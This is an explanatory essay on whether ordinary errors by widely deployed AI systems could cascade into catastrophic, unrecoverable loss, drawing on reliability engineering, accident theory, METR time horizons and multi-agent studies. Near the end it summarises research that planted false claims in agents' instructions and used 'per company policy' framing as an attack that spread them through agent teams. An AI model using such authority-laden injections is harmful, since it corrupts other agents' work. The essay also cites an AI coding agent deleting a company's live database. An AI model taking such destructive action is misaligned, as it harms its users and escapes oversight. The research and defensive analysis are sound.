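# Catastrophic risk from unreliable AI systems deployed at scale, and whether such failures are recoverable

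## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Catastrophic risk from unreliable AI is the possibility that AI systems which usually work will make ordinary mistakes that cause very large-scale, perhaps irreparable, damage. The systems do the jobs people gave them, such as approving payments or installing software, and sometimes they get one wrong. The worry comes from the number of systems in use, and from the fact that many of them now take each other's output as input. This risk is narrower than most of what is called AI risk, because it excludes people using AI as a weapon and AI trying to seize control.

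Laid out in full, the claim is a chain:

1. An AI system makes an error.
2. The error passes through dependent automated layers: automated systems that each act on the output of another, with no person checking in between.
3. Many systems fail together, either because one failure causes the next (a cascade) or because they share a cause such as the same model or the same update (a common-cause failure).
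4. Repair fails. The fallback, meaning the people, procedures or simpler machines that could do the job instead, is missing, too slow, or down as well.
5. The loss becomes permanent.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a joint breakdown of this kind "correlated automation failure". Some links have much more evidence than others. AI errors happen every day, but nobody has observed the last link. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, trace a similar path from a local disruption to a permanent loss and insist that each link needs its own argument. Showing that AI can cause severe disruption doesn't show that every attempt at recovery would fail.

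They write the end of the path as an identity:

P(permanent loss through catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

Here Q is the probability that humanity avoids every permanent outcome, given that the catastrophe has happened. The terms are not given numerical values, but they separate disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is from disagreement about how likely it is to be permanent. Someone can think large AI-caused disasters are fairly likely but permanent ones are close to impossible.

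### Reliability is not average accuracy

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over time and under given conditions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies this idea to AI and adds that a reliability claim means little without evidence, a stated definition of failure and stated operating conditions. An average test score alone provides none of these.

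Two AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by using software tools) can both score 80% but differ in consistency. Suppose one always succeeds on the same eight tasks out of ten, while the other has an 80% chance of succeeding on each task every time it tries. People can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but the second might fail on any of them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference with a consistency score, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task over repeated runs. The first agent gets 1 and the second gets 0.36.

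The study ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two sets, one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service. Accuracy rose a lot over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little. Newer models estimated more accurately how often they would be right, but they still often failed on a second attempt at a task they had just done correctly. The results come from only two task sets and could change with different software around the models. Still, they are decent evidence against assuming that reliability rises in proportion to capability.

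### Scale, and why the count of errors matters less than it seems

An error rate that sounds negligible can stop sounding so at volume. Suppose AI systems take a billion actions a day and get one in a million wrong:

1,000,000,000 × (1 / 1,000,000) = 1,000 errors a day

That is 365,000 a year. If the models became ten times more reliable, the number would fall to 100 a day, but a tenfold growth in use would bring it back to 1,000. At this volume the first link of the chain is practically certain, so the dispute has to be about the other links.

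By the same arithmetic, if 365,000 errors a year are to cause a catastrophe less than once in a thousand years on average, fewer than one error in 365 million can pass through every link in the chain. That requirement is strict, but it might still be met easily, because a great many errors are as minor as a wrong date in an email that nobody acts on. Multiplying the number of actions by the error rate can't show whether it is met.

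The average also leaves out timing. A thousand errors a day for a year adds up to the same total as 365,000 errors on one day and none on the other 364. A repair crew that could handle a thousand errors a day would be overwhelmed by 365,000 at once. Failures that cluster like this are called correlated failures, meaning that systems go wrong on the same occasions more often than they would by chance.

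Severity also matters. Suppose, using invented figures, that nearly all of the thousand daily errors cost $10 each, for a total of $10,000 a day, but one error in a million costs $10 billion. The expensive kind happens about once in a thousand days, so it averages $10 million a day, a thousand times as much as all the other errors together. Someone who kept careful records for a year would have about a 69% chance of never seeing one, and in that case would report that errors cost $10,000 a day.

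Losses of this sort are heavy-tailed, meaning that the largest cases are so large that they dominate the total and make averages unstable. Adding one more event to the record can multiply the average loss, whereas adding the tallest person alive to a sample of a thousand people changes their average height by less than a millimetre. Tail risk is the risk from very unlikely and very damaging outcomes like these.

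Pan and colleagues describe agent failures in these terms, most of them benign and some catastrophic, though this is a general observation and not a measured distribution. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look fine on average. But their severity scale has a ceiling. It gives a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25 and a high-severity one a weight of 1, so the worst case counts for four times as much as the mildest. That ratio seems reasonable for mistaken refunds, but in the invented example above it is a billion to one.

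### What recovery means, and three grades of loss

Recoverability is whether people can restore an acceptable state after a failure, how fast they can do it, and what they must spend or give up. Calling a failure "recoverable" is very vague without specifying what would be restored, who would restore it, how quickly, and with what expense or sacrifice.

How recoverable a failure is depends on its circumstances as well as the technical event. In a case Rabanser and colleagues cite, Replit's AI coding agent deleted a company's live database. After a deletion like this, the company's own engineers might restore the records from a backup in an afternoon, at the cost of some wages and lost sales. The same deletion would be less recoverable if the company had let those engineers go because the agent had taken over their work, or if the database belonged to a hospital and was down for a week.

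Engineers usually measure the speed of recovery. Pan and colleagues list mean time to detect a failure, mean time to repair it, and how often a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) succeeds. Detection time deserves its own measure because damage starts when the error occurs, before anyone discovers it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that switching off a faulty system prevents further harm but does not undo what people and other machines have already done with its output.

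Harm is "irreversible" if no available effort can undo it on the timescale that matters, so a claim of irreversibility has to state the timescale. If a fishery takes sixty years to return, the loss is permanent for the people who fished it but temporary for a planner thinking in centuries. (Legal definitions of irreversible harm draw the line differently.) A long wait doesn't prove that a loss is permanent. If a country has not recovered ten years after a disaster, then on Sienicki and Sienicki's account, a report should say only that it has not yet recovered; calling the loss permanent takes a further argument about why every realistic route to recovery has closed.

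Most scales of AI risk run along a single line from small to large. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, start with harm to individuals and localities, move up to catastrophic risks, which reach roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, and end with existential risks, from which humanity never regains its potential. The trouble with one line is that size and permanence come apart at the bottom of it. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, treat potential irreversibility and scale as separate criteria, which seems right. For the chain above, three grades of loss matter:

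- A severe but recoverable disaster. Payments stop across a continent for two weeks, the costs are enormous, and then payments work again.
- A local irreversible loss. An automated system gets a dose wrong and a patient dies.
- A permanent loss for civilization. Sienicki and Sienicki count three forms: extinction, a collapse from which no viable civilization can return, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future.

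Real disasters combine these grades. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, and European society recovered. "Recoverable" here describes the society, even though the deaths were permanent. The claim "AI has already caused irreversible harm" can therefore be true of individual deaths while adding almost nothing to the case for the last link.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The best-known theory of how small errors become large accidents predates modern AI. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in some technologies, however hard people try to prevent them. He started from Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where much of a reactor core melted in 1979. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) describes four failures there. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily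 have handled any one of the four alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading instrument readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

Two properties matter in Perrow's account. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators can't readily see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has this property, and an assembly line mostly doesn't. Tight coupling means that a system has no slack. Its steps follow quickly in a fixed order, there is only one way to do the job, and nobody can pause the process or make substitutions. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find another teacher or reverse a bad decision next term. A dam is easy to understand but tightly coupled, since nobody can pause a failure once it starts. Perrow expected unavoidable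 accidents in systems with both properties, because complexity causes failures nobody foresaw and tight coupling lets them spread before anyone understands them.

Automated layers that depend on one another look tightly coupled almost by design, because taking out the person between them also takes out the pause that person provided. How complex their interactions are depends on the deployment. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses a related term, "strong coupling", for a somewhat different problem, in which AI agents are so close and similar that they keep trusting one another's harmful actions.

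Perrow was most pessimistic about the natural remedy, which is to add another safeguard. An alarm or a backup pump is another part that can fail, and it has its own connections to the rest of the system. Adding one part to a system of 100 creates 100 new pairs that might interact. One of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device. In 1966, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as an extra safety feature broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Safeguards can also make people more confident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) attributes the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* partly to trust in a backup seal, which failed because the main one did.

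When Perrow called such accidents "inevitable", he meant that they will happen eventually, not often, and he thought catastrophes were rarer still. His encyclopedia entry points out that hundreds of chemical plants could for decades have had a disaster like the gas leak that killed thousands at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, but only one such disaster has happened. The US government counted 17 American releases in 20 years with similar potential, but each lacked some other condition for catastrophe, such as the wrong wind or a crowd of people nearby without warning. People could have prevented Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and Perrow classed none of them as normal accidents (he addressed Fukushima in a later essay, The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*).

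Perrow also changed his mind about coupling in the wider world. When computers with two-digit dates misbehaved in 2000, the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. This is probably the most useful historical evidence against the middle links of the AI chain, but it is limited because everyone knew the date and spent heavily on repairs before it came.

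### The high-reliability reply

Some organizations run dangerous, complicated operations for years with few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, which were studied alongside air traffic control and a Californian electricity grid to challenge the idea that accidents are normal. The carriers seemed likely to run badly, because their crews were young and almost all of them turned over every forty months or so. But training never stopped, and nearly everyone aboard taught one job while learning another. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, and faced no penalty for being wrong. When budget cuts took only two weeks from one carrier's preparation time, the risks to its crew and equipment visibly rose.

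Dietterich (2018) applied the lesson to AI in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, arguing that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI together have to work as a high-reliability organization.

Dulac and colleagues argue that the aircraft carriers don't refute Perrow, because the systems in these studies had slack. Air traffic control keeps aircraft well apart and divides the sky into sectors with few connections, so controllers can correct a mistake in time. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. On this reading, the safe organizations are safe partly because they are loosely coupled, which is what Perrow would have predicted. Karlene Roberts concedes in *Organizing for Reliability* that the original research looked at units that may not represent the larger organizations they belong to. The practices may well transfer to AI,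 but they require people who are present, well practiced and free to stop the work, and dependent automated layers remove those people.

Dulac and colleagues argue, against both schools, that reliable parts don't guarantee a safe system. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although its legs and software both worked as specified. The legs produced stray signals as they unfolded, and the software treated these as touchdown and shut off the engines too early. Pan and colleagues give an AI example in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No part has obviously failed, so testing each part more thoroughly would not necessarily catch the problem.

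They reply to Perrow that he considered only one kind of remedy, adding backups. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify a system, or loosen its coupling, though these changes usually reduce efficiency. And they can prepare for failures whose causes they can't foresee, as shipbuilders do when they fit lifeboats without knowing every way a ship might sink.

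## How small errors add up over a long chain of steps

A job with many steps can go wrong at any of them. Suppose that every step has to succeed, and that steps fail independently, meaning that a failure at one step makes failure at another neither more nor less likely. Then the chance of finishing the job is the success rate of a single step, p, multiplied by itself once for each of the n steps:

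P(success) = pⁿ

Engineers call this arrangement a series system. An AI system that gets 99.9% of its steps right will finish a ten-step job 99% of the time. Over 1,000 steps it does much worse:

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

A system that makes an error on one in 1,000 steps fails almost two thirds of thousand-step jobs. To finish 99% of them, it would need an error rate of about one in 100,000. A step can also be a whole automated layer. Ten dependent layers that each handle 99% of cases correctly would together handle about 90% correctly.

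Both assumptions matter a lot, and real work often breaks them in ways that make the average job more likely to succeed. If the system still makes one error in a thousand steps, but later checks fix 99 of every 100 errors, a thousand-step job succeeds 99% of the time. If nothing catches the errors, but they come in bursts of ten, the same average error rate means one burst per 10,000 steps, so about 90% of thousand-step jobs contain no errors. However, the jobs that do go wrong contain ten errors instead of one or two.

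Some evidence suggests that agents' errors cluster. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed records of 22 models that each attempted 108 tool-using tasks three times. In 22.5% of the model-and-task pairs, the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. Lee counted a tool call as off the usual path if most successful runs on that task never used the tool. One such call made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the path too. Successful and failed runs looked alike for the first half of their length and diverged later.

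Lee estimates that restarting the one-third of runs that had strayed furthest by the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points. This is indirect evidence about errors, because an unusual tool call isn't necessarily a mistake. A restart also only helps if the abandoned run hasn't already taken an irreversible action, such as sending a payment or deleting files.

### Half-lives

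The steps in real work are hard to count, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates, from a fitted curve, that the model has an even chance of success. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in 2025, using 170 tasks, mostly in software. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes.

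Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for the gap. The hazard of a process is its chance of failing in the next moment, given that it hasn't failed yet. If an agent's hazard is the same for every minute of human work in a task, its success rate halves with each added stretch of fixed length, much as a radioactive sample decays. Writing T50 for the 50% horizon and t for the length of the task:

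P(success) = (1/2)^(t / T50)

An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work therefore has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. To find the horizon for any other success rate q, set the left side to q and solve for t:

T(q) = T50 × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

If an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, the tasks it can complete 80% of the time are about a third (0.32) as long as those it completes half the time. (As a check, three stretches at 80% each give 0.8³ = 0.51, close to a half.) For 99% reliability the fraction is about a seventieth (0.0145), and each further nine of reliability divides the task length by roughly ten. So an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

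METR's horizons were then doubling every seven months. Ord used the model to calculate that, on that trend, agents' 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after their 50% horizon did.

A constant hazard model fitted the 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve, with one free parameter instead of two. It predicts that an AI system's 80% horizon will be a third of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was a quarter, which was within the margin of error. People did noticeably better than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at fixing earlier mistakes, though combining people of different abilities in one curve could produce the same pattern.

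### Why the hazard seems to fall

The half-life model fits newer AI models less well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists time horizons from METR's data file, and the last column below adds what a constant hazard rate would predict.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon under constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 114 minutes |
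| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 232 minutes |

Any single row is weak evidence, since the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. But all three models fail on short tasks more often than we would expect from their success on long ones if the hazard were constant. This suggests the hazard starts high and then declines.

Other analysts reached the same conclusion by fitting Weibull curves, whose shape parameter is 1 when the hazard is constant and below 1 when it declines. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Hamilton found shape parameters between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord then gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis, writing in 2026 that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their hazards decline as a task goes on. If that were right, an agent that had got through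 the first few hours of a long job without failing would be increasingly safe to leave alone.

In a November 2026 paper, Zhao shows why the data can't support this conclusion. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a constant 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a constant 10% chance. The average success rate is 50% for one-hour tasks, (81% + 1%) / 2 = 41% for two-hour tasks, and 36.5% for three-hour tasks. Someone who saw only these averages would conclude that agents have a 50% chance of getting through the first hour, 82% for the second and 89% for the third. The chance appears to rise because most of the hard tasks fail early, so nearly all the remaining successes are on easy ones, even though no agent has become more reliable.

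Ord warned of this effect in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao states it precisely. Whenever a model's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, as in all three rows above, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can reproduce METR's curve perfectly, and so can tasks whose hazards rise.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in six out of six runs on fewer than 2% of them.

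Running the same task several times helps to separate the explanations. If hazards are constant, two successes on a one-hour task are exactly as likely as one success on a two-hour task (41% in the example above). Requiring four successes in four attempts should then cut the 50% horizon to a quarter of its length. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's runs in which the horizon shrank only by a factor of about 2.3, which under Zhao's model means that the hazard rises during a task.

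That inference also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps standing alone. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two open models by asking for either a given number of steps or twice as many and comparing accuracy on the steps common to both. Accuracy was always lower in the longer version. Much of the drop seems to come from the longer lists the models had to handle. So METR's curve alone can't show whether hazards rise or fall within a task, but Zhao's experiments give a reason to expect p to get worse as n grows, an effect the simple formula leaves out.

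The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AIs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AIs barely changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

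### The latest horizons and the missing 99% figure

By May 2026, METR's tasks had become too short to test the best models, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, the four-year delay that Ord calculated between the 50% and 99% horizons would shrink to a little under two years.

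The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the earlier analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. It also found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in the suite it introduced in January, and estimated the rest.

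Unattended work needs higher reliability than any of these figures describe. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, for which good human times are hard to get. The result would also depend heavily on the choice of curve and on a few broken tasks. For example, assuming a constant hazard, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. Extending METR's type of curve through the measured 50% and 80% horizons gives about 20 seconds.

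A technical note from METR reports that models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and that these failures flatten the whole fitted curve. When the analyst changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. METR expects the true 99% horizon to follow an upward trend similar to the others. That may well be right, but it doesn't establish where the 99% horizon is now.

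Performance on ordinary work may also lag well behind performance on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Because the extrapolated horizons are not METR measurements, the exact ratios deserve little weight, but noise is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

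### Which errors remain as models improve

A horizon compresses everything about an agent into one success rate. Rabanser and colleagues, whose consistency score came up earlier, divide reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency includes that score, and also whether repeated runs take similar actions at similar cost.
- Robustness is whether performance holds up when a tool breaks, a data format changes or someone rewords the request.
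- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and is higher for its successes than for its failures.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule and how bad the consequences are.

The researchers used 165 assistant tasks from a test called GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, after discarding 24 τ-bench tasks that others had found to contain errors. Besides the repeated runs, they gave each model five rewordings of every task and injected tool faults at a 20% rate. The small overall gain in reliability came mostly from τ-bench, with barely any on GAIA. Most models handled the injected faults well, but many still did worse when a task was reworded without changing its meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. On GAIA, some of the newest models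 were worse than earlier ones at telling their successes from their failures.

Safety improved more clearly, with recent models breaking fewer rules. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common were incorrect charges and refunds. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both older than GPT-6 Astra, so the results may understate what current agents can do. But the researchers turned off random sampling wherever they could, which probably made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

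Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model's errors are systematic or random. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error a model makes consistently, and variance is the error that changes from one attempt to the next. A system that always sends one supplier's payment to an old address shows bias. A system that occasionally picks a different wrong address, and usually gets it right on a second try, shows variance. The study's main measure, "error-incoherence", is variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0 when all the errors are systematic to 1 when they are all random.

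The researchers took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repair and safety questionnaires. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The random share was still larger in the longer attempts, although they were about equally accurate. In larger Qwen3 models, errors were less random on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

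Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their finding only partly supports this. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the number of random errors falls. If variance drops from 10 units to 8 and the rest of the error drops from 10 to 2, incoherence rises from 50% to 80% even though the system has improved on both. The measure also requires a known right answer, which much real work lacks, and all of the models tested are from 2025 or earlier. Separating random errors from consistent ones is still useful, because random errors have a simple remedy. In the study, combining several attempts made errors less incoherent.

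### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took that remedy to an extreme. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that had to produce the whole solution in one go did well up to five or six disks and then failed almost every time. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the formula pⁿ gives a less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁰ chance of finishing 20 disks.

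The researchers split the job into single moves. For each move, the system made a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, giving it the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returned the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call, counting each answer as a vote, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

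The mathematics of the voting is simple enough to derive. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, that there is only one wrong answer to compete with, and that an answer wins when it is k votes ahead. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. It has k more wrong votes than right ones, where the original had k more right ones, so it is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely. Adding up over all sequences gives:

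P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each vote is right 99.9% of the time, accepting a move once it leads by two votes gives a wrong move about once in a million, so the whole puzzle would be solved about 35% of the time. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a billion, and the puzzle would be solved about 99.9% of the time.

Each extra vote of lead therefore makes a wrong result about a thousand times rarer, which allows a job a thousand times longer at the same overall risk. This is why the votes needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If r stands for (1 − p)/p, the chance of any wrong result in s steps is roughly s × r^k. To hold that chance at some small level d:

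k ≈ ln(s/d) / ln(1/r)

Going from a million steps to a billion adds one vote to the required lead. The total cost is proportional to s × ln(s), where s is the number of steps, so it grows only slightly faster than s.

Splitting the task into short calls is as important as voting on the answers. If each call had to produce many moves, few answers would be entirely right and hardly any two would match, so the expected cost would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call.

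This is a strong counterexample to the idea that long chains of AI steps must fail. The chance of success falls as pⁿ only if nobody corrects errors. Here correction was inexpensive and used a model far from the best available. But the conditions were very favourable. The researchers chose the steps in advance and supplied a strategy that works. The position of the disks contained nearly all the information a call needed, so no call depended on a long history. The researchers could compare answers by exact match, and because they knew the correct moves, they could measure the error rate before choosing k.

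Some office work, such as copying records from one database format to another, comes fairly close to this. Debugging a complicated program doesn't, because each fix can reveal a new problem that makes sense only in light of what the programmer has already tried. Open-ended work often has no agreed list of steps, its answers can't be matched word for word, and a good answer may not be the most common one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. A vote among those designs would still have selected one, even though none was useful.

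Voting also needs errors to be independent, and some errors in the puzzle were not. If all had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves at most, but before filtering they were both wrong on many more. One move needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced the problem by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or too long, since accuracy fell to around 90% once answers passed about 700 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Before the full run, they had also compared two trials on 10,000 sampled moves and found no move that both got wrong. This was a weak test because each trial had about ten errors, so moderately correlated errors could easily have produced no overlap.

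Correlated errors weaken any vote, and the worst case is a step that the model gets wrong more often than right. Suppose one step in 100,000 is like this, perhaps because an ambiguous instruction leads every copy of the model to the same wrong answer. A million-step job would contain about ten such steps, and its chance of finishing without an error would be well under 1%. Adding votes by requiring a larger lead would make the wrong answer even more likely to win on those steps.

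## How errors spread between AI systems and why systems fail together

AI systems can fail together in a cascade, where one passes its error to the next, or from a common cause, such as shared training data. A check between two systems can stop a cascade, but it does little if a common cause would lead the checker to make the same mistake.

### One false statement in a chain, a hub and a mesh

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false statement in teams of AI agents and counted how many agents adopted it. The statement was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They counted an agent as adopting the statement if its output repeated or relied on it, but not if the output rejected it.

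The researchers tested six popular software frameworks for building such teams, two for each of three layouts:

- In a chain (LangChain and MetaGPT), each agent hands its work to the next. The error advanced in steps, one agent after another.
- In a hub (LangGraph and CrewAI), a supervisor agent directs several workers. Once the supervisor adopted the error, most of the workers had it almost at once.
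- In a mesh (AutoGen and CAMEL), agents broadcast to one another. The error had spread through nearly the whole team within three steps.

In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the error. Some of these teams had an agent assigned to review the others' work, but that didn't reliably stop the error from spreading.

In the hub, an error that started with the supervisor reached 100% of agents in both frameworks, while one that started with a worker reached only 10% in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI. A supervisor can therefore limit the spread of its workers' errors.

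Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model much like those used for infectious disease. Suppose an agent reads the output of m others, and s₁ to s_m are the chances that each of them has already adopted the error. If an agent with the error passes it to a given reader with probability b in each round, a reader without it adopts it with probability:

1 − (1 − b·s₁)(1 − b·s₂)…(1 − b·s_m)

The reader escapes only if every one of these exposures fails. Agents that have adopted the error also drop it again with probability d in each round. In a mesh of n agents that all read one another, an error held by very few agents will grow if:

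b × (n − 1) > d

The values that best fitted the mesh experiments were b = 0.37 and d = 0.025, so the error would grow even in a team of two. In the chain, d was 0.005, and in the hub it was zero. Agents almost never dropped the error once they had adopted it, so even a slow spread would eventually reach nearly all of them.

These results probably overstate how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because the researchers put the false statement in the first agent's system-level instructions, which models generally treat as authoritative. When they sent a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the team's final result in fewer than 12% of runs in nearly every setting. The main exception was MetaGPT on multi-step calculations, at 47%. When they added a phrase such as "per company policy", the claim got through in 85% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks. They designed these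 messages as attacks, but an honest mistake can carry the same authority. For example, an out-of-date policy document can look to an agent like current company policy.

The team also measured how many rounds of contaminated work came before a correction. The average was 1.0 for corrections at step 2 and 3.9 for corrections at step 6. This is a reasonable measure of how much work there is to redo, but it rises with delay almost by definition, so it doesn't show that late corrections are more likely to fail.

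A filter on the messages helped a lot. It split each message into separate claims, blocked those that contradicted claims it had already confirmed, and could look up evidence for the rest. With the filter, the error stayed out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. However, the filter uses a language model to judge claims, so it could make the same mistakes it is meant to catch.

### What the 17.2 figure measures

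In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team layout on six benchmarks, keeping the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same. Compared with a single agent, teams of independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, teams whose members debated with each other by 7.8, and teams under a central coordinator by 4.4.

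The seventeenfold figure is a "trace-level" ratio. The researchers analysed the text that agents produced while working and estimated how much extra work came from failures of coordination. It does not mean that teams gave seventeen times as many wrong answers. The researchers' ratio of failed tasks is far smaller, at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Overall, single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, centrally coordinated teams failed 53.7%, and independent teams failed 63.0%, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate. After the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification factor on its own had no statistically significant relationship with performance.

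The 17.2 figure reflects mistakes that nobody filtered, not mistakes that spread from one agent to another. The independent agents never read each other's work, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them.

The same study has better evidence that checking reduces errors. Teams in which a coordinator or other agents cross-checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, whereas teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more. The reduction was largest in financial analysis, at 31.4%, probably because numbers are easy to verify. But centrally coordinated teams took almost four times as many turns as a single agent, and they succeeded only half as often on a planning game whose steps had to be done in order.

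### When agents weaken an error

Passing work through several agents can also reduce unsupported claims. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains of two or three agents, in which each agent after the first revised the earlier answers to questions on subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire. The study scored each answer from 0 (no unsupported claims) to 1. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.42 after the first agent to 0.27 after the third. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%, which suggests that the revisions removed some true details along with the unsupported ones.

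The improvement along the chain might show only that Llama 3 makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3, regardless of position. GPT-5.3's average score is identical to the average for the first position, and Llama 3's is identical to the score for the third, so each position evidently always held the same model.

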